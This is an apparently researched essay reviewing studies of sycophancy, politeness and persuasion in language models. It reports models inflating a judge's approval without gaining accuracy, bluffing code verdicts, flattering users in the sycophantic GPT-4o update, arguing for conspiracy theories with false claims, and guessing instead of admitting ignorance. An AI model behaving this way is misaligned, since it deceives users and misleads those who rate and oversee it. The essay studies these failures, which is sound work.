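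### Rewards that a program can check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared rewarding a judge's approval with rewarding correct answers on school maths. A small Qwen model wrote answers, judged them without knowing the correct ones, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, accuracy improved slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate in the same way.

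The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. If 20% of answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer, the gap is 80 points. Zhou measured a gap of 73.5 points. Accuracy was low in that case because the answer format prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason in full, it was right about 84% of the time before it was trained for approval, and the gap afterwards was 8.6 points. Better models therefore leave less room for a gap on questions they can mostly answer, but not on questions that remain hard for them.

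Zhou's most useful result is that the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it tried to check a proposed answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge of the turmeric post could similarly write down what one person's recovery can prove before reading the niece's argument. The improvement might be smaller, though, because comparing two arguments is harder than comparing two numbers.

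Automatic checks can also miss errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small models to write code using tests that some wrong programs could pass. Wrong programs that earned the reward didn't become more common during training, and the models improved. This differs from Wen and colleagues' programming result, perhaps because their reward used only the two easiest tests, which left more errors to exploit.

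The problem is harder when a program can check one verdict but not the other. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) had models decide whether a piece of code was correct. A model could call the code buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a program can confirm, or it could call the code correct, which tests can't prove. The researchers gave a reward b for every verdict of "correct", even when the code had a bug, and a reward r for an input that did make the code fail.

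If a working input earns r and the model finds one with probability p, trying to find one in buggy code earns pr on average, while calling the code correct always earns b. Training should therefore favour honesty when pr is greater than b. With p at 0.7 and b at 1, r has to be more than about 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings with small models, including one where "I don't know" was the safe answer. The model did not end up bluffing in any run where pr exceeded b at the start. In some runs where pr started slightly below b, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at finding bugs before bluffing became dominant.

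A higher reward for finding faults isn't always better. When pr was three times b, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who tried to stop a model from flattering users by heavily rewarding criticism could end up with a model that invents faults.

The same trade-off could arise when someone asks a chatbot to comment on an argument. "This looks sound to me" is pleasant to hear, takes no work and is hard to disprove. Pointing out a flaw takes effort, and the rater may not be convinced. If raters score praise as highly as criticism they accept, training should favour praise under this rule.

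## Whether courteous and fluent wording misleads readers

If readers can recognize a bad argument despite its courteous wording, a model that writes one does little harm. Most experiments on readers vary something other than courtesy, such as friendliness, the number of facts, or whom readers believe they are talking to. One experiment that did vary politeness found that polite wording made false answers slightly easier to catch.

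### Polite answers and false facts

In Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, 196 students took a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Some had no help, while others read replies from a simulated chatbot that was either neutral or polite. The chatbot was wrong on nine questions, and each wrong answer matched one of the four options.

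The neutral replies came from commercial chatbots, with some editing. To make the polite versions, the researchers had a chatbot add politeness markers such as "with respect". The polite replies were about ten words longer.

Students with the polite chatbot were modestly better at telling its false replies from its correct ones, and they were also more cautious about accepting what it told them. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let H be the share of correct replies that a person accepts and F the share of false ones, which is the false positive rate. The usual measures are

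sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table uses invented figures to show how each effect alone would change what people accept.

| Reader | Correct replies accepted | False replies accepted | Sensitivity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
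| More cautious only | 71% | 29% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| More sensitive only | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Both changes lead people to accept fewer false replies, but caution alone also leads them to reject more correct ones. Researchers can't distinguish the two changes with an experiment that shows people only false information.

Pak and colleagues had expected more caution, reasoning that a neutral reply can unintentionally make readers feel ignorant, so that they trust themselves less and rely on the machine more. Earlier research on automation gives mixed support. In a flight simulator study they cite, people using polite but unreliable automation performed about as well as people using rude but reliable automation, and trusted it about as much. This is closer to the worry about laundering, because politeness made up for unreliability. Later studies didn't consistently find this benefit, and one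 found that poorer etiquette improved performance when the automation was more advanced.

The polite replies also differed from the neutral ones in ways other than politeness. One false reply credits Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. The polite version adds "Records show", which sounds like evidence, but ends by saying that Fabbroni's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which could make readers doubt the claim. The wording is also awkward, which may make readers more wary. More fluent polite replies might have had a different effect.

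The quiz also encouraged scrutiny. Before each answer, students rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of its reply and their trust in it, and they learned immediately afterward whether their answer was right. After a few mistakes, they would have known that the chatbot was unreliable. People who ask a chatbot about a knee problem rarely get such feedback. The experiment is still evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that politeness always makes falsehoods more believable.

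### Warm and conversational chatbots

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot's answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions with the chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could also search the web or use another chatbot. That error rate is high, but chatbots often got these questions wrong at the time. One question was which single animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito, which isn't a single animal.

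The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's replies and was meant to keep their claims the same. Its replies were more flattering than ordinary courtesy, since each one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often. The effect of 0.72 in log-odds would raise a 50% chance of agreement to 67%, but the margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to nearly four times the odds. Accuracy on these questions didn't fall significantly. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one.

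Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was nearly the same, at 0.66, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). The similarity suggests that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, they became less cautious about agreeing, but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth would then help people if the chatbot is usually right and harm them if it is often wrong.

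The effect appeared even though participants could check the answers. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Whether they looked anything up depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether they looked things up.

In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 participants who believed they were testing a health assistant used either a more or a less conversational chatbot. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry's (2026) Penn State article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants who used the more conversational version trusted it more and found its information more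 credible.

Liao and Sundar explain the result by the negative machine heuristic, people's assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. They argue that a conversational manner makes this assumption less likely to come to mind. If they are right, the manner changes what readers think of the speaker, not how well they follow the reasoning. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether people would also have trusted correct answers more.

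The researchers also varied how people could check the information. Some had no means of checking, some saw a warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and others could choose whether to click one. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the group that had to click gives better evidence that checking itself reduces trust.

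### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

Laundering concerns arguments, and a wrong answer to a trivia question contains little reasoning for courtesy to hide. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing laundering because it examines false verdicts that come with a reason. Participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". Others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

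Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false had a larger effect, lowering belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an organisation that provides abortions, was planning an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation describes a bus tour to promote a campaign with a different name. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't show that the event in the headline was. The niece's argument about turmeric has the same kind of gap between reason and conclusion.

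Readers noticed some of these gaps. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the average increase in belief from explanations. For true headlines, the difference was similar but not statistically significant. This suggests that bad reasoning makes a writer somewhat less credible, so a rewrite that hid the gap could make the writer more convincing.

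The result on validity is weaker than the result on explanations. There were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation. The researchers didn't write both a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline, so the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe in the first place. They also didn't vary tone. Honest and deceptive explanations had similar length, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, so none of these can easily account for why deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did.

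Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations were more persuasive because they were more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that people's ratings had more room to move toward the deceptive explanations. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating of its truth much when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts the doubt.

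People who did well on a test of reflective thinking weren't clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. A courteous leaflet about turmeric might therefore mislead confident amateurs as easily as beginners, though participants rated their own knowledge.

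### Arguing for and against conspiracies

Chatbots can also mislead people by arguing with them over a whole conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Three of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

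The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale. The last column gives the share of the chatbot's factual claims that an automatic fact-checker rated false when the chatbot argued for a conspiracy.

| Chatbot | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
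| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, these chatbots had no consistent advantage when they argued against conspiracies. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote them. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

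Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against their conspiracy theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. Arguments against conspiracy theories also had much more effect than arguments for them on what people were willing to post online. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

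In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot promoting a conspiracy as more collaborative than the one arguing against it, and its arguments as stronger and more informative. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), the chatbot promoting the conspiracy averaged 0.83 in the first experiment and the other averaged 0.41. These ratings don't show that courtesy helped a bad argument, because the researchers didn't make either chatbot more courteous. Costello and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot arguing against a theory was challenging them while the other was taking their side.

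It is therefore unclear whether readers believe an argument because its author seems collaborative, or find the author collaborative because they welcome the argument. However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, the chatbots arguing against conspiracies scored higher on a combined measure of strength, informativeness, collaboration and impartiality. The pleasant impression may not extend to the newer models.

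Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of its arguments for conspiracies by roughly two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of cases in which it didn't promote the conspiracy as instructed, often because it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When GPT-4o did argue for the conspiracy, it still had 64% of its usual effect.

The chatbot could still mislead without lying outright, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context or putting two true statements side by side so that they seemed to support a false conclusion. This is called paltering, and it is closer to laundering than outright lying is. It was also the tactic estimated to do the most harm to shoppers in Liang and colleagues' online store. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points. A fact-checker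 who examined each sentence separately would miss much of the problem, because the fault lies in the conclusion the sentences are used to support.

### The number of claims as a rival explanation

Courtesy matters much less if readers are persuaded mainly by the number of facts they see. The strongest evidence that they are comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models in this study, and that their attitudes moved by about 10 points out of 100 on average. Depending on the model, a conversation had 41% to 52% more effect than a single written message.

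The researchers randomly assigned models different instructions, then compared the number of factual claims each instruction produced with how much people's attitudes changed. Instructions that led to more claims were more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and background made little difference. Further training for persuasion increased persuasiveness more than making the model larger did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

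A list of facts can make a weak argument persuasive regardless of its tone. A chatbot promoting turmeric could accurately describe the spice's chemistry, its history in medicine and the number of people who buy it without showing that it cured someone's knee. A reader who judged the argument by how much evidence it seemed to contain would be impressed, and a blunt list might work as well as a gracious one.

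*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested the explanation against skilled people. In experiments with 6,923 participants, AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, experts who had received coaching matched it. To find out how much of the AI's advantage came from the number of claims, they fitted a formula that can be simplified to

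attitude afterwards = a + b × log(claims) + c × AI,

where AI is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. The full version also accounts for other differences between conversations. The logarithm means that going from 5 claims to 10 has the same effect as going from 10 to 20. If c shrinks once the formula includes the number of claims, those claims can explain part of the AI's advantage. The results suggest that they explain much of it, and people who made more claims were more persuasive too.

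Neither study fully isolates the effect of the number of claims. Telling a model to use more facts may also make it sound more confident or knowledgeable. Slowing an AI down and shortening its messages reduces the number of claims, but it also removes the impression of effortless command that long, instant replies give. To separate the effect of the number of claims from that of fluency, researchers could compare how readers respond to ten claims in smooth prose, the same ten in clumsy but understandable prose, and only three in smooth prose.

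The number of claims also can't explain Yazan and colleagues' result, because the warm and neutral replies were meant to contain the same facts. Tone can therefore matter separately. It may have had an effect in the political study too, but a smaller one than the study's strongest factor. The two effects could also combine, with courtesy keeping a reader in the conversation long enough to encounter more claims.

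These experiments probably overstate how much AI persuades people in everyday life. Simon points out that researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign first has to get people's attention. But someone who asks a chatbot a health question is already listening, so the difficulty of getting attention does less to protect them from a misleading answer.

### Whom readers think they are talking to

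People may also resist an argument less because they think it comes from a machine. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking either to an AI or to another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's position.

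People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to their belief that an AI's position is fixed and that there is little point in trying to change it. Participants in pilot studies said that AI can't hold a real opinion or that its position is programmed in.

The replies came from the same kind of model with the same instructions, so courtesy can't easily explain the difference. The topics also had no wrong answers, so the experiments can show that people became easier to persuade but can't show that they became easier to mislead. Still, arguing back is one way to find a flaw, and the niece's friends might challenge her post about turmeric on a forum but accept the same text from a chatbot. A courteous tone might also discourage people from arguing back, which would be easy to test by counting their objections.

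### The same fallacy in blunt and courteous wording

None of these experiments gives readers the same fallacious argument in a blunt and a courteous version and measures whether they spot the fallacy. Pak and colleagues varied politeness but tested false facts, while Danry and colleagues studied invalid reasoning without varying its tone. In the published version of the headline study, Danry et al. (2025) describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that measured how well people recognise logically flawed statements. People did better when an AI system turned its explanation into questions than when it told them the answer, but the experiment didn't vary the tone of the flawed statements.

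The test that would settle the question for raters would also work for readers. It compares courteous and blunt versions of arguments known to be sound or faulty. If the blunt version contains an insult, the test also needs a plain version with neither insults nor courtesies, because rudeness may put readers off an argument whatever its logic. Suppose readers accept a faulty argument 30% of the time with an insult and 40% of the time in both the plain and courteous versions. Removing the insult then made the argument more acceptable, but adding courtesy had no further effect. If readers instead accepted the courteous version 50% of the time and the plain version still 40%, courtesy itself would have raised acceptance.

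Readers should decide whether the reasons support the conclusion, then point to any step that fails. For the turmeric post, a correct answer would be that one recovery can't show what caused it. Asking only whether they agree with the conclusion isn't enough, because someone may reject the post out of dislike for supplements, or see the fallacy and still believe that turmeric works. Readers should judge sound arguments too, since otherwise someone who finds fault with everything would appear to detect fallacies very well.

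Researchers could readily run such an experiment. If courtesy raised acceptance of faulty arguments from 30% to 40%, they would need about 350 independent judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. Showing that courtesy misleads people, and doesn't just make them more trusting, takes more data, because acceptance of faulty arguments has to rise more than acceptance of sound ones. If acceptance of sound arguments stayed at 70%, comparing two versions would take roughly 680 judgements for each combination of wording and soundness, or about 2,700 in all. Danry and colleagues collected nearly nine times as many in their experiments.

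Several judgements from one person aren't independent, so the number needed would be higher. The choice of arguments matters as much. A result based on one post about turmeric might depend on what people already think of turmeric. Testing a range of topics and fallacies would show whether courtesy hides bad reasoning in general, and which faults it hides best. Courtesy might do little to hide an obvious contradiction but make readers less likely to notice when a writer moves from "some people improved" to "the treatment works".

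## How released models trade honesty against courtesy

Chatbots often have to comment on a user's poem, plan or argument, and if the work is bad, honesty and courtesy conflict. Psychologists have a mathematical model of how people handle this conflict, and researchers have used it to measure how language models handle it.

### A polite speaker's three goals

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, describe a speaker who wants to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good and to come across as caring about both. The speaker gives each possible remark a score:

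score = a × ln(chance that the listener guesses the speaker's real opinion) + b × (rating the listener expects) + c × ln(chance that the speaker makes the intended impression) − cost of extra words.

The weights a, b and c add up to one. The speaker chooses each remark with probability proportional to exp(α × score), so a larger α makes the speaker choose the highest-scoring remark more consistently.

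Suppose a friend's poem deserves zero hearts out of three. The table uses invented figures for what the friend would conclude from three remarks. Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights, 0.36, 0.11 and 0.54 (they sum to one before rounding), for people asked to be both informative and kind. The scores leave out the penalty for extra words.

| Remark | Friend's estimate of the chance of zero hearts | Hearts the friend expects | Chance of seeming both honest and kind | Score |
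|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% | 0.1 | 10% | −1.27 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 15% | 1.3 | 50% | −0.91 |
| "It was amazing" | 5% | 2.6 | 10% | −2.04 |

With α at 4, the speaker would say "It wasn't terrible" 80% of the time. The scores become −0.01, −0.43 and −0.42 without the third goal, using the weights of 0.54 and 0.46 that Yoon and colleagues estimated for a two-goal version, and the blunt remark then has the highest score. In this example, the speaker is indirect to look both honest and kind, and the friend concludes that the poem probably deserves at least one heart.

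Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, who chose what a speaker would say by combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, people more often chose indirect remarks such as "It wasn't terrible". Their choices were at least 50,000 times more probable under the three-goal model than under any version with fewer goals.

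The model also implies that a speaker who wants to look informative will be harsher than one who only wants to inform. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a whole group could become too critical this way, which resembles what Habryka feared on LessWrong.

The weights describe people's choices but may not reflect their motives. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* argues that speakers also follow the conventions of their community. Convention is an obvious alternative explanation for a language model's choices, since the model learns by reproducing text.

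### Fitting the weights to language models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same scenarios, with ratings from one to five stars. The models chose from the same eight remarks and answered yes-or-no questions about what each remark meant. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices.

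When the instructions didn't mention tact, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that reasoned before answering put more weight on looking informative than those that answered at once. On a scale from 0 (looking purely kind) to 1 (looking purely informative), they scored 0.23 higher with a little reasoning and 0.21 higher with a moderate amount. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also put more weight on actually informing the listener, while Google's showed no significant change. However, some of these comparisons were between different models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, so other differences in training may have contributed.

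Reasoning had a different effect when the researchers told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. With reasoning, all three companies' models gave less weight to being informative and more to appearing kind. The change was largest between no reasoning and a little reasoning. More reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee more candour, because it can also help a model follow an instruction to please.

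Instructions changed how models weighed honesty against courtesy much more than they changed how people did. Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to serve a company's interests, so a shop's instructions to its chatbot could matter more than the balance the model learned in training.

Murthy and colleagues describe the weights under the instruction to please as a signature of sycophancy. They had predicted the pattern, but they didn't check whether models trained to be sycophantic also show it. The fit to language models is also looser than the fit to people. On held-out choices, the estimated weights only halved the average squared error of random weights.

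### Whether the balance comes from ratings

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights across eight training runs with public data. The runs combined two starting models (Qwen and Llama, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters), two preference data sets and two training methods. The data sets were UltraFeedback, which contains AI ratings that emphasise instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF, which contains people's choices of helpful and harmless answers.

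The weights that models gave to informing and to the listener's feelings changed most in the first quarter of training. Models trained on UltraFeedback ended up giving more weight to informing, while those trained on HH-RLHF gave more to feelings. But the starting model mattered more than the training data. Qwen gave more weight to informing than Llama did whichever data they were trained on, and the two didn't converge.

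This is some evidence that ratings aren't the main cause, but it doesn't show that web text is. Both starting models had already been through their developers' later training, so the difference between them could come from either pretraining or that later stage. The runs were also short, and in half of them the reward came from a model trained partly on both data sets, which would have made the data sets' effects more alike.

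Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, provide a rough check by testing some models before and after their developers' later training. They compared what each model said when it had no stated goal with what it said when told to be informative, kind or both. If later training taught models to put feelings first, their choices without a goal should have moved closer to those they made when told to be kind. Instead, the correlation between the two fell from 0.73 to 0.54 for a large Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.53 for a large Llama model.

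For Qwen, the correlations with the other two goals fell by about as much, so its choices may have come to differ more between instructions. Llama's choices without a goal became more like its choices under the informative goal, with the correlation rising from 0.58 to 0.75. Neither result suggests that later training made kindness the default, at least for short verdicts on other people's work.

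The released models didn't all have the same default. When given no goal, GPT-4o made choices that had a correlation of 0.99 with those it made when told to be informative. Llama-3.3-70B's choices without a goal were closest to those it made when told to be both informative and kind. Even when told only to be informative, models sometimes softened their verdict on poor work that people would say "was bad".

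### Hedges around praise

Zhao and Hawkins then asked 156 people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B to reply in their own words, and asked another 156 people which replies they preferred. This second group preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of comparisons. The figure was highest, at 72%, when the goal was to be informative.

Zhao and Hawkins's *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the example of a poem that deserved zero hearts. Asked to be both honest and kind, a person wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model praised the poet's effort and potential, then added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". Neither reply reveals how bad the poem was, but the model's is more useful because it at least names a fault.

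The models' wording differed most from people's when the work was good. As the ratings rose, people used more compliments and other ways of building rapport, and relied less on hedges and indirect wording. The models also added compliments but kept hedging. When the goal was to be informative about a poem worth two hearts out of three, a person called it "pretty good", while a model praised most of it but mentioned "room for improvement in a few places".

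These results don't show that people preferred the models' replies because of the hedges. The overall mix of politeness strategies differed only slightly between people and models, and it did not differ significantly between winning and losing replies. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the judges often overlooked the stated goal and rating and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. The judges may also have liked the models' more formal style, or the models may have written longer replies than people bothered to type. The judges were all onlookers, and a poet might react differently to a hedged verdict on their own poem.

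Constant hedging still makes a chatbot's feedback hard to interpret. Zhao and Hawkins give the example of "your analysis seems reasonably sound", which could mean that the analysis has weaknesses or could be how the chatbot expresses full approval.

Suppose half of all analyses are seriously flawed. If a colleague hedges on 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones, a hedge means an 80% chance of a flaw. If a chatbot hedges on 90% of the flawed ones and 70% of the sound ones, a hedge raises the chance only from 50% to 56%. Readers who take the chatbot's hedges seriously will waste time looking for flaws that aren't there, while those who learn to ignore them will miss real warnings. DeVilling's proposed remedy would use hedges as warnings, but this can only work if the model leaves them out when it has good evidence.

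The models' replies did reflect quality in other ways. Judges who knew the true rating preferred the reply written for it over one written for a different rating 76% of the time when models wrote the replies, and 71% of the time when people did. But this doesn't show that a poet could work out the rating from the reply. Researchers could test that by hiding the ratings and asking readers to guess them from the replies. If readers guessed less accurately from the models' replies than from people's, the models' courtesy would be obscuring information.

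### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Encouraging someone's anger isn't courteous in the sense of sparing people's feelings, so the update is better evidence that approval can distort a model than that politeness can.

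One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like the askers on Stack Exchange, these users rated replies to their own questions. The niece might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praised her turmeric post, although criticism would have served the post's readers better.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward favours a frank answer by 1 point, users' ratings favour an agreeable one by 2 points, and those ratings make up 20% of the total reward. The frank answer then leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. A change that raises the users' share to 30% cuts the lead to 0.1. A second change that raises it to 40% puts the agreeable answer ahead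 by 0.2, even though a test of either change alone would still show the frank answer ahead.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed for a related reason. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

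OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about human kindness. If the speaker also considers how the listener will fare later, criticizing a poem can be the kinder choice, because the poet can then improve it before others read it.

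OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company changed and how it decided to release the update. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison of the model trained with and without the extra reward.

The case also shows the limits of written rules. OpenAI says its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, "explicitly discourages" sycophancy, but the company had no test to show whether the updated model complied. It then promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the model.

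### How often models guess

Factual questions test a different kind of honesty, which is whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge across business, law, health and other fields, reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. The lowest rate in late 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Since the rate covers only questions the models didn't answer correctly, they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions.

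Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than any other model on the test, 79% at its maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which means it guessed on about 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. On questions it couldn't answer, it was about 14 times as likely as the two Gemini models to give a wrong answer.

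A model can also guess rarely without having much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, had the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%. The rate can also change between models from the same developer. On the first version of the test, in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The questions have changed somewhat since then, but that is unlikely to explain a fall to 4%.

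Models may guess because of how developers score them. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, even a wild guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in the net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Training that never penalised wrong answers could produce this result even if it never rewarded courtesy.

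If the leading chatbots are about equally polite, as casual use suggests, courtesy can't explain why their rates differ so much. The rates don't measure wording, though, and a wrong answer that begins with a courteous "I believe" may do less harm than one stated as fact. Artificial Analysis's separate test, AA-PersonalityBench, measures how models communicate rather than whether they are right. Comparing results from the two tests could show whether more courteous models also guess more, although such a link could have other causes.

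### Why released models can't identify the cause

Researchers would need to know how a model would have behaved without civility norms to show that those norms cause it to present bad arguments well. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish all of the text, filters, ratings and rewards they use. OpenAI says its rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users, but it doesn't give the weight of each.

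Any observed habit therefore has several possible explanations. A chatbot that hedges its praise may have learned to do so from academic prose, from example answers written by cautious people or from raters who dislike sweeping claims, or it may be following hidden instructions. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to avoid harm may be responsible, but they didn't test this. GPT-4o-mini's frequent weasel words on political questions could have any of the same causes.

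Comparing different developers' models doesn't isolate the effect of a civility norm, because the models differ in many ways at once. Comparing versions of one model is better, but the GPT-4o update combined several changes. The experiments that trained models to be warm came closer because the researchers controlled the training data, although they varied warmth rather than a civility norm.

Developers could answer the question without publishing their data. They could train two copies of a model with the same text and rewards, except that raters for one copy would see each answer with its courtesies removed. Outside researchers could then compare how often each copy presented a faulty argument as sound and how often readers believed it. A difference would show that the raters' response to courtesy affected the model. The experiment would miss any effect of moderated forums or toxicity filters,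 because both copies would learn from the same text.
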